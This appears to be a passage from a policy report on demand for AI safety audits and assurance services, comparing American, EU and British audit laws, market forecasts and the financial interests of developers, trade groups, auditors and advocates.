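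The draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would create more demand than any of the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it for discussion in June 2026. According to the Assembly committee's summary, it would require large frontier developers to hire a federally licensed IVO twice a year.

The federal auditor would also have a harder job than the Illinois one, because it would have to judge whether a developer's safety framework was adequate as well as whether the developer had followed it. A developer that followed a lax framework could therefore fail the audit. A new federal centre would license the IVOs, review their findings, refer possible violations to the US attorney general, and suspend or revoke licences. But this is still a draft, and no developer has to prepare for it.

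The first sales to frontier developers may instead come from the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed in September 2026. According to Reuters, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They will therefore choose their auditors a month before minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

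The federal government may also do some of the checking itself. Latham & Watkins mention a June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. Government testers could find dangerous flaws without bringing any revenue to assurance providers, and a developer whose model has been reviewed this way might see less need to pay for a private review.

### Fixed, conditional and expected demand

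Demand is fixed if an enacted law obliges someone to pay an outsider, even if the duty starts later. It is conditional if the buyer can lawfully avoid the purchase, and expected if it depends on a law that has not been passed.

| Demand | Service | Start | What could reduce sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | New York City bias audits | July 2023 | Employers decide that they are exempt |
| Fixed | EU audits of very large online platforms | Already under way | The EU narrows the law or removes platforms from its list |
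| Fixed | Illinois audits of frontier developers | January 2028 | Developers pay the penalty instead |
| Fixed | EU assessments of AI in products such as lifts | August 2028 | The EU postpones the duty again |
| Conditional | White House accord audits | 31 December 2026 | Companies break or reinterpret their promise |
| Conditional | EU assessments of biometric systems | December 2027 | Developers follow official standards and assess themselves |
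| Conditional | Audits under California's SB 813 | After the state designates IVOs | Courts give the audits little weight |
| Expected | Twice-yearly federal audits | No date | Congress doesn't pass the bill |

Virginia is missing from the table because licensing auditors would not by itself create any demand.

Demand fixed by law is not always the most reliable. New York's law has been in force for more than three years, yet fewer than one in 20 of the employers in the student survey had posted an audit. The six well-known companies that made a public promise to the White House may well comply more reliably, at least in the first year, because a broken promise would be easy to notice. The Illinois duty is legally binding and also covers a few prominent companies.

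If Congress passed the Great American AI Act, each large frontier developer would need two audits a year instead of the one Illinois requires. If Congress overrode state AI laws without adding a federal audit requirement, the Illinois mandate, the only American one for frontier developers, would end before anyone had to buy an audit under it.

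## Market forecasts for AI safety services, and how far they can be trusted

The laws passed so far oblige only a few frontier developers to buy audits, yet published forecasts for AI safety services range from a few billion dollars a year to $276 billion. The forecasts differ mainly in what they cover. Some cover only software that protects AI systems from attack, while one includes technologies that do not exist yet. The sellers in these forecasts include cybersecurity companies and AI developers as well as assurance providers.

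### How the UK government counted its market

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to measure Britain's AI assurance market. According to DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), an estimated 524 firms supply that market.

| Type of firm | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 | Build AI and also supply assurance |
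| Diversified firms | 182 | Supply assurance alongside other services |
| Specialists | 84 | Sell assurance as a core business |
| In-house adopters | 33 | Use AI and do some of their own assurance |

Together these firms added an estimated £1.01 billion of value to the economy. Value added is a firm's sales minus what it spends on goods and services from other firms, so it is smaller than revenue. For the whole British AI industry, the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* puts revenue at £23.9 billion and value added at £11.8 billion. If the ratio is similar for assurance firms, their revenue is about £2 billion.

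Independent auditors receive only part of this money. The 84 specialists account for £360 million of the value added. AI developers are the largest group of suppliers, and DSIT suggests this may be because they have inside information about their models. An audit law might require some of these developers to buy from someone else. DSIT leaves out universities and non-profits because they don't provide commercial services, so a British evaluator that worked like METR would add nothing to the total.

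To learn about buyers, another consultancy, DG Cities, surveyed 1,347 business leaders in seven industries and interviewed 30 more. Of the survey respondents, 98% knew of risk assessments, but only 62% knew of bias audits and 35% of red teaming. Only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing British rules. These answers suggest that many businesses could use help, but they don't measure how much businesses would pay for it.

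DSIT also estimates unmet demand, the amount by which possible spending on assurance exceeds sellers' current turnover, at between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion. The top of that range is nearly five times the bottom, so even the present size of the opportunity is uncertain. Some of the possible spending may also never happen, since a business that would benefit from an audit may decide to do without one.

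### From £6.5 billion to £18.8 billion

Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* estimates that the market's value added could grow from £1.01 billion in 2024 to £6.53 billion by 2035, or about 18.5% a year. The estimate assumes that the market keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many of today's obstacles remain.

Even the past growth rate is uncertain. DSIT describes its report as the first survey of this market, so the five-year rate must have been reconstructed without an earlier official series. As evidence of rapid growth, DSIT says the number of specialist firms rose in two years to 84, from the 17 identified in the government's 2023 study of the AI industry. Some of that increase could come from a more thorough search.

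Small differences in the growth rate also compound over 11 years. The market would reach £4.7 billion at 15% a year and almost £12 billion at 25%, so a figure as precise as £6.53 billion overstates how much anyone knows.

Ministers presented the projection with more confidence than the consultants, Frontier Economics, did. The title of the UK government's press release, *Ensuring trust in AI to unlock £6.5 billion over next decade*, credits trust with unlocking the money, and the text describes the market as "set to grow six-fold". But Frontier Economics had projected that growth from past trends, with many of the obstacles still in place, so the £6.5 billion does not measure what new policies would add.

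Ten months later the UK government published its assurance roadmap, which projected £18.8 billion by 2035. Both projections have the same starting value and final year, so they differ only in the growth rate, which rises to about 30.5% a year in the roadmap. The earlier projection assumed that past growth would continue and many obstacles would remain, while the roadmap assumes that Britain removes the barriers to widespread use of AI. The roadmap gives no calculation linking that assumption to the £18.8 billion.

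At £18.8 billion, assurance would be larger than the British AI industry was in 2024. That is possible, because the AI industry's value added roughly doubled between 2023 and 2024. But for assurance to stay the same size relative to the industry, the industry would have to reach about £220 billion by 2035. If it grows more slowly, businesses would have to spend a larger share of their AI budgets on assurance for the forecast to hold.

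The roadmap is also inconsistent about the number of sellers. The minister's foreword mentions 524 companies, but the introduction gives an estimate of 161 British firms from the same 2024 analysis. The number 161 does not match any of the four groups in that analysis or any combination of them.

### The $276 billion forecast

The largest forecast comes from Juniper Ventures, an investment firm. *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024), a briefing for a British think tank, reports Juniper's projection that the global market for "AI assurance technology" will grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. The market would have to more than double every year, on average, for seven years.

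Juniper's definition covers software, hardware and services that help organisations manage risks from AI. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways list examples including compliance audits, watermarks for AI-generated images, content moderation, tamper-proof cases for computer chips and the use of AI to research AI safety. They say the category, unlike the British government's catalogue of existing techniques, covers technologies that "do not yet exist or are still in their infancy", so some of the expected revenue depends on inventing or developing them.

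One check is to compare the forecast with expected business spending on AI. ISE Magazine's *New Report Projects $8 Billion Opportunity for AI Systems Security by 2030* reports a forecast by the research firm Dell'Oro Group that businesses will spend nearly $400 billion a year on AI systems by 2030. If both forecasts were right and businesses were the only buyers of assurance, they would spend 69 cents on it for every dollar they spent on AI. That ratio is hard to believe, even though governments and AI developers would buy some of the assurance and Dell'Oro may have underestimated AI spending.

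Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways use the forecast to estimate what Britain could gain. Britain had about 8.5% of the global cybersecurity market in 2022, and the same share of $276 billion would be almost $24 billion, or £18 billion, a year by 2030. The calculation is reasonable as an illustration, but any error in the global figure causes a proportional error in the British one.

*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) still cites the $276 billion forecast, in the same paragraph as the government's £18.8 billion. The first figure is global and covers a very broad category, while the second is British value added under a favourable assumption, so they are not two independent signs of a huge market. Juniper also has a financial interest in the market's size. DNV, which has put $2.5 million into Juniper's second fund, describes Juniper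 as investing only in AI assurance.

### What the commercial forecasters count

Research firms that sell market data give much smaller figures. Gartner (2026) expects worldwide spending on "securing AI" to rise from $2.8 billion in 2026 to $4.8 billion in 2027 and $7.7 billion in 2028. The forecast covers software and platforms, such as tools that stop employees from pasting confidential files into a chatbot. Governance platforms, the part closest to compliance work, account for only $462 million of the 2027 figure, and almost half the total is in a category called "other".

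Dell'Oro expects its own category, AI systems security, to grow from virtually nothing today to nearly $8 billion by 2030. Nearly 60 companies already sell such products, which include red teaming and tools that monitor AI agents as they work. Gartner and Dell'Oro both published in 2026, but Gartner found a market worth $2.8 billion while Dell'Oro found almost no market. Actual spending can't have differed that much between the two reports, so the gap must come mainly from how each firm defines the market.

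Forecasts can also use the same word for different products. Global Insight Services' *AI Governance Market Analysis and Forecast to 2034* projects that the AI governance market will grow by 22.9% a year from $0.9 billion in 2024, which would make it about $1.4 billion in 2026. Gartner puts governance platforms at $275 million in 2026, about a fifth as much, but expects that segment to grow by 68% the following year.

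Morningstar's *Cybersecurity Landscape Report 2026* forecasts a $60 billion market for "AI security" by 2030. That category apparently includes AI that defends ordinary computer systems, which is a different business from making AI safe. Grand View Research's *AI Trust, Risk And Security Management Market Size, Share & Trends* forecasts a market of $7.44 billion for the same year.

| Forecaster | What it counts | Earlier figure | Later figure |
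|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Economics | Value added by British assurance suppliers | £1.01bn (2024) | £6.53bn (2035) |
| UK government | The same, with barriers to AI adoption removed | £1.01bn (2024) | £18.8bn (2035) |
| Juniper Ventures | Assurance technology, including future inventions | $1.6bn (2023) | $276bn (2030) |
| Gartner | Software that secures AI systems and controls their use | $2.8bn (2026) | $7.7bn (2028) |
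| Dell'Oro | Protection for AI applications, models and agents | Almost zero (2026) | Nearly $8bn (2030) |
| Global Insight Services | AI governance | $0.9bn (2024) | $7.1bn (2034) |

Several of these figures are close to $8 billion, but they cover different products and years, so they don't confirm one another. They also can't be added together, because the same monitoring tool might be counted in three of them. The headline figures are free, but checking the methods can mean buying the full reports, which cost between $4,750 and $7,950 from Global Insight Services and Grand View Research.

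### How much depends on new laws

The forecasters' different reasons for growth are the best available guide to how far each forecast depends on regulation. Gartner attributes growth mainly to the threat of cyberattacks. Even if all governance platform sales depended on new laws, removing them would lower its 2027 forecast only from $4.8 billion to $4.3 billion. Some other segments may also include compliance spending, but most of this market would probably survive without mandates. Dell'Oro similarly links its forecast to the amount of AI that businesses deploy.

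Other sources give regulation a larger role. Global Insight Services' *AI Safety Tools Market Analysis* lists regulatory pressure among the drivers of demand and attributes North America's lead partly to its strong regulatory focus. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways expect compulsory standards to increase demand for assurance, much as emissions standards increased investment in clean technology. They recommend a three-year plan to introduce such standards in Britain, partly because companies hesitate to develop products while the rules are unclear and demand for some technologies is weak.

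The British projection of £6.53 billion extends growth from a period when Britain had no compulsory AI audits, so it does not depend on new British law. But some of that past growth may have come from companies preparing for laws abroad. DSIT cites research showing that British buyers increasingly had the EU's AI Act and New York City's bias audit law in mind when they looked for assurance. The EU has since postponed many of the Act's requirements, and few New York employers have published audits.

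Forecasts of regulation can fail as easily as forecasts of revenue. In 2024 the British government said it would place binding requirements on the companies developing the most powerful AI. *Where are we now with AI assurance*, an article from the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, reported an expectation that domestic regulation might emerge towards the end of 2025, but Britain still has no law imposing those requirements.

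The security software in Gartner's forecast isn't a speculative market as defined here, because businesses already buy it for their own protection. The market in Juniper's $276 billion forecast is speculative, since it relies partly on services that nobody has yet shown to work. Compulsory audits of frontier developers are less speculative than that because Illinois has already passed a law requiring them, but they are also a very small market.

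### An estimate from below

The simplest way to estimate the market for frontier audits is to multiply three numbers:

annual revenue = number of developers × audits per developer each year × average fee

Estimating annual revenue from audits requires the number of developers, the number of audits each one needs and the fee per audit, and there is little public information about any of them. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors, so eight developers is a reasonable assumption if a couple more come under the Illinois law. That law requires one audit a year. If each specialist costs $400,000 a year, including salary, equipment and overheads, an audit by ten specialists working for three months would cost $1 million, and one by 50 specialists working for six months would cost $10 million.

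On these inputs, all of which are assumptions, the market is worth between $8 million and $80 million a year. The table shows how this estimate changes if the law becomes stricter or the work becomes more expensive.

| Scenario | Developers | Audits a year | Fee | Annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law, small audits | 8 | 1 | $1m | $8m |
| Illinois law, large audits | 8 | 1 | $10m | $80m |
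| Twice-yearly audits, as in the draft federal bill | 8 | 2 | $10m | $160m |
| More developers and very expensive audits | 20 | 2 | $25m | $1bn |

The last scenario is extreme. Each developer would pay a $25 million fee twice, and that fee is close to the most that Arthur Andersen could have earned from auditing Enron's accounts in its final full year as auditor. Even so, the total is only about a fifth of Gartner's forecast for securing AI in 2027. Eight developers buying audits at $10 million each would need about 60 apiece that year, or more than one a week, to reach the forecast.

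Forecasts in the billions must therefore rely on the many businesses that use AI. If a monitoring tool costs $50,000 a year, about 96,000 customers would bring in the $4.8 billion. That many customers is plausible for a software market, but a law covering a handful of frontier developers would add almost nothing to the total directly. Citing the large forecasts as proof that frontier audit mandates will create an industry confuses two separate markets.

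The small market could still support good firms. A provider that won half of an $80 million market and kept a fifth of its revenue as profit would earn $8 million a year. That might justify developing the $20 million biological weapons test from the earlier example. If the market were only $8 million, the low end of the range, the same provider would earn $800,000 a year and take 25 years to recover the investment.

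### Could safety services pay for AI?

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal. A $10 million audit would cost it 0.02% of that. The whole $80 million market would equal 0.16%, and the money would go to auditors rather than to OpenAI.

Developers could earn more by selling safety products themselves. If OpenAI won a tenth of the market Gartner forecasts for 2027, it would earn about $480 million, roughly 1% of its present revenue. It would also face strong competition. Gartner expects established software companies to keep their lead in governance platforms and larger cybersecurity firms to buy many of the start-ups in other segments. Google is better placed than most developers because it owns Wiz, the leading seller in a neighbouring cloud security market that was worth nearly $4 billion in 2025.

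None of the forecast revenue comes close to justifying the money going into AI. S&P Global (2025), the credit rating agency's parent company, cites studies suggesting that the industry will need trillions of dollars in annual revenue to fund the computing power it expects to use by 2030. Dell'Oro's forecast of $8 billion would be less than 1% of even $1 trillion. Juniper's $276 billion would be more than a quarter, but that money would go to many kinds of seller, and much of it would be a cost to AI developers and their customers.

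S&P Global's own projection shows that forecasts can also be too low. It expected annual revenue from generative AI software to reach $103 billion by 2029. Just over a year after that projection, OpenAI alone had annualised revenue of about half that amount. The market for safety services may therefore grow large even if there are good reasons to doubt the forecasts for it. If businesses use far more AI than forecasters expected, they may also buy more monitoring and security software.

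Developers might gain far more from the trust that safety services create than from selling the services. If compulsory audits raised OpenAI's sales by 1%, the extra $500 million would be more than six times the total cost of audits in the largest of the Illinois scenarios. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways argue that standards would have this kind of effect, and in 2024 they attributed the slow adoption of AI largely to worries about data security, bias and false answers.

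Since then, businesses have bought a great deal of AI without compulsory audits. Gartner (2026) separately forecasts that worldwide spending on AI models and platforms will rise by 63% in 2026, to $64 billion. Customers might have bought even more if they had trusted the products more, but these figures can't show whether they would have. A better test would compare sales to similar businesses before and after an audit requirement, ideally in places where the requirement began at different times.

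### Who would do the work?

Demand produces revenue only if someone can supply the service. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist frontier evaluators have a few hundred full-time staff in total. If there are 300 and each brings in $400,000 a year, they can carry out $120 million of work. The eight $10 million audits in the Illinois scenario would occupy two-thirds of them. Twice-yearly audits of the same size would need 400 people, even if none of them did other research.

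New AI auditors are hard to train quickly. The UK government reports that there is no clear and accessible route into the profession. Assurance providers mostly train staff themselves because outside courses are expensive or have little practical use. Some certificates exist, but none are issued by an organisation accredited by the national accreditation service.

The same roadmap describes incentives for investing in new assurance methods as "currently weak", and the government has set up an £11 million fund to help. This assessment fits poorly with the projection of £18.8 billion. Investors who believed the projection would presumably want to fund the methods themselves, although they might be waiting for clearer rules or hoping that a competitor will pay for the basic research.

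Karner and colleagues interviewed 15 officials and suppliers in British defence, policing and national security in 2025 and found similar problems. Skills gaps, poor access to information, unclear guidance and a lack of long-term funding limited supply. A shortage of skilled staff can also increase demand, because a government department that can't test its own systems has to hire a firm that can. But these firms recruit from the same small group of specialists, so the department may not find one able to do the work.

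Some of the most capable buyers of AI assurance have little need for outside providers. Intelligence agencies adopted AI early, when few firms sold assurance, so they built their own teams and still do most of the work themselves. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, also gives away Bailo, a tool for managing and reviewing AI models. This in-house work may make AI safer, but it brings assurance providers no revenue. Police forces rely more on outside firms, but they tend to return to the same few vetted companies, which makes it harder for new firms to win contracts.

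A law could make the shortage worse if it gave companies little time to comply. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813, Anthropic published a proposal in June 2026 that would require developers to engage a qualified independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. The proposal also called for steps to expand the supply of evaluators. Six months may be enough time to sign a contract, but it is very little time to train a team.

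A shortage of specialists can make the market look healthier than it is. Suppose eight audits cost $5 million each, and then competition for specialists doubles the fee. Revenue rises from $40 million to $80 million, although the auditors do no more work. Automated testing could let a small team run many more tests at a lower price, so revenue might fall even as the audits improved.

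## Who has asked for the requirements, who has opposed them, and what each stands to gain

Some of the companies that would have to pay for compulsory audits have asked for them. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois law before the governor signed it, according to the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813. Trade associations for AI developers have opposed audit bills in California. Supporters of those bills include non-profits with no income to gain from them, as well as the assurance providers that would earn the fees.

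### Anthropic: compulsory tests and pooled funding

In March 2024 Anthropic expected the law to require outside testing eventually, but thought industry, government and academia should experiment first because it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today". By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted binding rules. His essay *Policy on the AI exponential* argues that risks that once seemed abstract are now "clearly here", and that governments should regulate AI models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

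Under this proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If a model failed, its developer could not release it, or would have to withdraw it if it was already in use.

Anthropic published a policy framework with the essay. It includes these terms for evaluators:

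- The evaluator has no financial interest in the developer, and the people doing the review have no major conflicts of interest.
- The developer gives the evaluator its unredacted risk report, access to its most capable models and reasonable answers to questions.
- The evaluator publishes its own review, which states whether it disagrees with the developer's estimate of the risk and whether the developer was right to redact parts of its report.
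- The evaluator must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what it likes, including complaints about how the developer behaved during the review.

These terms would take some control away from a developer. In Illinois, the developer publishes the audit's findings, whereas under Anthropic's terms, the evaluator would publish its own review.

In the framework, Anthropic also asks governments to help evaluators stay independent, either by paying them or by arranging pooled funding. But it lists pooled funding among several steps to build up the profession, separately from the duty to engage an evaluator, so a government could adopt the duty without the fund. Each developer would also engage its own evaluator, and a fund doesn't help much if developers can direct its money to the most lenient one. New York's vehicle inspectors charged fixed fees and still passed cars that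 should have failed, because drivers could choose where to go.

Anthropic has financial reasons both to support and to oppose the requirements. Suppose a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year expects a new model to raise that by a tenth. Each month of delay costs it about $417 million in sales, more than 40 times a $10 million audit fee. Supporting a power to block releases can therefore cost a developer much more than supporting an audit.

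The rule would also apply to Anthropic's competitors, and complying might cost some of them more. Anthropic already has an ISO certificate and has worked with METR on a pilot risk assessment, so it would have less to change than a developer that had never allowed an outside review. It might also win customers who worry about safety. Anthropic could have written this framework out of either sincere conviction or commercial calculation.

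### OpenAI and its trade association

On 9 September 2026, the day Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, OpenAI said it supported both laws. It also urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Fifteen days earlier, the Business Software Alliance, which lists OpenAI as a member, had written to oppose SB 813. The Assembly committee's July analysis listed neither OpenAI nor Anthropic as a registered supporter, though legislators later rewrote much of the bill.

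The Alliance gave five reasons for its opposition:

1. It is too early to designate independent verification organizations, because California has not decided which uses of AI need outside verification.
2. The bill does not require these organizations to have experience, accreditation or independently validated methods.
3. California should build on international standards, since one international committee has already published more than 20 on AI.
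4. Courts would have to consider audits based on undefined standards, which could push companies into buying audits that are supposed to be voluntary.
5. Companies can manage the risks through impact assessments and risk management programmes.

A strong supporter of audits might also give the second reason. The fifth is more convenient for the Alliance's members, since a company can carry out an impact assessment itself, without paying an outsider or risking an unwelcome report. The Alliance would accept a legal duty to do these assessments for high-risk uses, so it doesn't oppose all regulation. It also wanted a provision in the law that the lack of an audit cannot by itself prove negligence. That would have protected members from lawsuits and made audits less valuable.

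The Alliance has more than 40 members with different interests, including the accounting firm EY, which might gain from selling audits, so we can't conclude from OpenAI's membership that it secretly opposed the bill. But membership does let a company support a law in its own name while an association it helps fund argues against it.

TechNet, a technology trade association, also warned that developers would face conflicting rules in different states. The California Chamber of Commerce said that the seven members of the proposed state commission could not know enough about every industry that uses AI. In an earlier letter against AB 1405, a bill to regulate AI auditors, both groups and two others called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said auditors needed professional standards and legal accountability. The groups may therefore have wanted tougher rules than the bill offered.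 Waiting for better rules would also have postponed any audits their members might have to buy.

A national requirement could benefit developers by replacing several state laws with a single rule. They might also ask for legal protection in return. In an article on the California State Senate's *In The News* page, the policy analyst Dean Ball says the technology industry could most easily unite behind a federal standard that shields developers from most legal liability. If Congress combined this protection with compulsory audits, developers could save far more on lawsuits than they spent on auditors.

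### Money in politics

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna have given money to Leading the Future, a political committee. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* describes the committee as accelerationist, meaning that it favours faster AI development. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* reports that it has raised at least $50 million. Its other donors include the AI company Perplexity and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

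Anthropic is the only disclosed donor to an opposing group, Public First Action, which presents its campaign as a fight against "Big Tech". Leading the Future discloses all its donors, but it also funds Build American AI, a non-profit that doesn't have to disclose its own. The Brockmans' donations show that a company's official position may be a poor guide to what its leaders fund, but the donations are personal and don't prove that OpenAI's support for audits is insincere.

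Companies sometimes hide their support. Futurism's *Open Secrets* describes how the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked child safety groups to endorse policy proposals. Lawyers working for OpenAI had founded the coalition, and organisers at several of the groups were surprised to learn this. The proposals closely resembled California legislation that OpenAI had backed. They may still be good proposals, but groups that didn't know about OpenAI's interest in them could not take it into account.

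### Safety products that developers sell

A developer that must monitor its own models could sell the monitoring software to others. Deloitte's *Turn AI compliance automation into downstream value* recommends that frontier developers automate their compliance with the California and New York laws, then offer the resulting tools to their customers as a product. One such tool might detect an attempt to steal a model and prepare the report that the law requires.

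Deloitte would presumably charge for helping to build these tools, so it benefits from making the laws look demanding and the opportunity look large. For example, it warns of fines of up to $30 million per violation. That figure needs checking, because it is ten times the highest penalty in the similar Illinois law. Deloitte does not estimate how much the new products would earn.

Revenue from developers' existing safety products is hard to isolate because companies usually report it as part of a larger business. Microsoft said in January 2023 that its security business brought in more than $20 billion over the previous year, about a tenth of its total revenue. Google paid $32 billion for the cloud security company Wiz. These businesses mostly protect ordinary computer systems, and they grew without any AI audit mandate.

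Microsoft and Google could sell AI monitoring tools to customers they already have, while OpenAI and Anthropic would have to build most of that business. Winning even a tenth of the market Gartner forecasts for 2027 would add only about 1% to OpenAI's revenue, so selling safety products is unlikely to be its main reason for supporting audits. A liability shield, greater public trust or a disadvantage for competitors could be worth much more.

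### Sellers of audits and their investors

Desai, the chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, points out that the White House accord calls for outside assessments without defining independence or specifying who is qualified to do them. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

Some of Desai's recommendations, such as accreditation, would suit Schellman, which is already accredited. Others would constrain it. Desai wants outsiders to review the quality of assessors' work, and wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start and to state what they did not examine. A firm that hoped to sell easy certificates would have little reason to ask for this. But all of these measures would still let the developer choose and pay its assessor, which is how Schellman gets its clients.

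Investors in assurance also have a stake in its growth. DNV, which sells assurance, said it invested in Juniper Ventures' second fund because AI assurance is "no longer optional". The fund's first three investments were Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; Alien Labs, which verifies the identities of people and AI agents; and Workshop Labs, which develops private AI systems for people who handle sensitive data.

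The organisations behind DNV's statement, Juniper's $276 billion market forecast and the paper arguing for frontier auditing have financial ties, so the three should not be counted as independent opinions. Apollo Research employs at least one of the experts who worked with Brundage on the auditing paper. DNV's investment shows that it believes in the market enough to risk money on it, but it could profit even if the services didn't reduce harm.

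Sellers nearly gained a formal role in writing California's standards. The July version of SB 813 reserved two of the commission's seven seats for businesses that develop or use AI. A committee amendment then reserved a third seat for an accountant with experience providing AI assurance. All three members would have come from industries with a direct stake, but legislators removed the commission in August.

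### Fathom, the sponsor of SB 813

Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification organizations, sponsored California's SB 813, which in that state means it proposed the bill and campaigned for it as an outside group. Fathom argues in its *Approach* that AI develops too fast for government regulators and that companies don't have enough reason to act in the public interest.

In *How Fathom's Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations*, Fathom co-founder Freedman uses the history of railway time to explain the idea. Freedman recalls that North America once had at least 144 local times, which led to missed trains and collisions. The railway companies agreed on standard time zones in 1883, but the federal government did not write them into law until 1918. Freedman also cites Fathom's polls, in which 65% of voters said they would trust a coalition of AI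 companies, scholars and policy experts to develop safeguards, compared with 50% for the companies alone and 45% for the federal government.

The railway example is only partly reassuring because the railway companies had strong reasons to solve the problem. Collisions destroyed their own trains, and missed connections annoyed their own passengers. An AI developer has less reason to prevent harm that falls mainly on strangers. However, Fathom's design includes government oversight, which the railways' agreement did not.

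Fathom is funded by philanthropists and takes no money from corporations, including frontier developers, but its funding statement doesn't name the donors. It would not earn audit fees itself, but it is closely involved with the people who would. Its staff list includes a vice president for "AI Assurance Provider Services", and Fathom says legislation is "necessary to fully catalyze this market". The organisations in Fathom's *Partnerships* include the audit firms BABL AI and Eticas and the insurance company Armilla AI, which also offers testing. Eticas separately registered its support for SB 813.

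Fathom's network also overlaps with the bill's academic supporters. Fathom's *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California* (2025) announced an open letter supporting the original bill, signed by the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others. Bengio and another signatory, Kay Firth-Butterfield, are now Fathom affiliates, as is Gillian Hadfield, who helped devise the regulatory market on which the proposal is based. Fathom's *Building solutions to navigate the transition to a world with AI* reports that Hadfield has joined a group of AI experts in California and that Newsom has ordered officials to implement SB 813 faster.

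None of this makes the scholars' arguments wrong, and people often join an organisation because they already agree with it. Researchers can also have a stake in seeing their ideas adopted, even if they earn nothing from it.

The bill's history provides some evidence that protecting developers was not Fathom's main aim. Freedman's early design offered certified developers "legal clarity" in negligence cases, and the first version of SB 813 gave them a defence against lawsuits. Legislators later cut that defence to one sentence about evidence, but Fathom still celebrates the law. However, campaign groups like to claim victories, and Fathom's assurance partners may gain from an official designation.

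### What policy experts told interviewers

Interviews give some idea of what companies do out of public view. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports 17 interviews with experts on American AI policy. Two covered government experience, five were with academics and researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, foundations and advocacy groups, including four in Europe. The researchers approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes each and took place in January and February 2024.

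The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways in which industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most.

| Form of influence | What it means | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding and access to computers | 10 |
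| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Relying on policymakers' deference to executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Shaping news coverage through sponsorship and relationships | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that companies would secure weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two doubted that this was happening. One said developers had not yet succeeded commercially, which is no longer true of OpenAI. The other said that rules could hardly add to the barriers facing a new company when training a model costs a billion dollars. That objection is still persuasive for frontier developers, but less so for smaller companies that adapt existing models.

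The experts disagreed about why companies sometimes ask for regulation. One thought some companies sincerely wanted to protect public health and safety. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies want the law to require what they already do, which spares them new spending and forces competitors to catch up. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies support regulation less in private than in public.

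Industry can influence auditors too. A policy analyst said that auditors attend and speak at the same events as the companies they may inspect, and thought independent funding would help. Pooled funding would remove the financial pressure on auditors but wouldn't end their friendships with people at those companies.

The interviews are better evidence of what informed outsiders believed than of what companies did. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before Illinois, California or Congress took up the audit proposals discussed here.

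### What companies argue in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) sorts ways of influencing or evading regulation into 27 mechanisms, such as lobbying and hiring former officials. Two researchers read each of 100 news articles and recorded the mechanisms they found. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around the time of three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, with the latest report dating from March 2025.

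They found 249 instances of these mechanisms and recorded the arguments that accompanied them. The most common arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 of the 100 articles, and that it is red tape, which appeared in 15. Appeals to national interest and competitiveness followed.

This complicates the theory that the AI industry wants mandates because it profits from them. If that were its main strategy, we would expect the articles to describe more companies demanding strict rules and fewer complaining about them. The California trade associations are more typical of the industry's response in the articles than Anthropic is.

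The method may have missed some demands for regulation, though. All 11 arguments that Birhane and colleagues identified favour less regulation, later regulation or self-regulation. A large developer's request for compulsory audits to burden its competitors would not fit any of them. The coverage also ends more than a year before Amodei's essay and the Illinois law.

The selection of articles also greatly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the private forum but only 3% of the Reuters reports. The two readers initially recorded the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion. The researchers say the study doesn't measure how much capture occurs.

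Birhane and colleagues are strong critics of the AI industry, yet they recommend independent audits as one way to resist its influence. The Omidyar Group's AI Collaborative funds their laboratory, and the related Omidyar Network supported SB 813. These funders may well favor audits for political reasons, but that is different from earning money by selling them.

### Telling sincere support from self-serving support

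A financial interest is a reason to check a claim rather than reject it, and it matters more when the claim is hard to check. Anyone can read the White House accord to see whether Desai is right that it leaves independence undefined, so Schellman's interest hardly matters there. Juniper's interest in a large market is a better reason for doubt, because readers can't check a forecast for 2030 in the same way.

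Many people can profit from audits, so general support for them is weak evidence of a supporter's motives. Support for a rule that would make the supporter lose money or control is better evidence.

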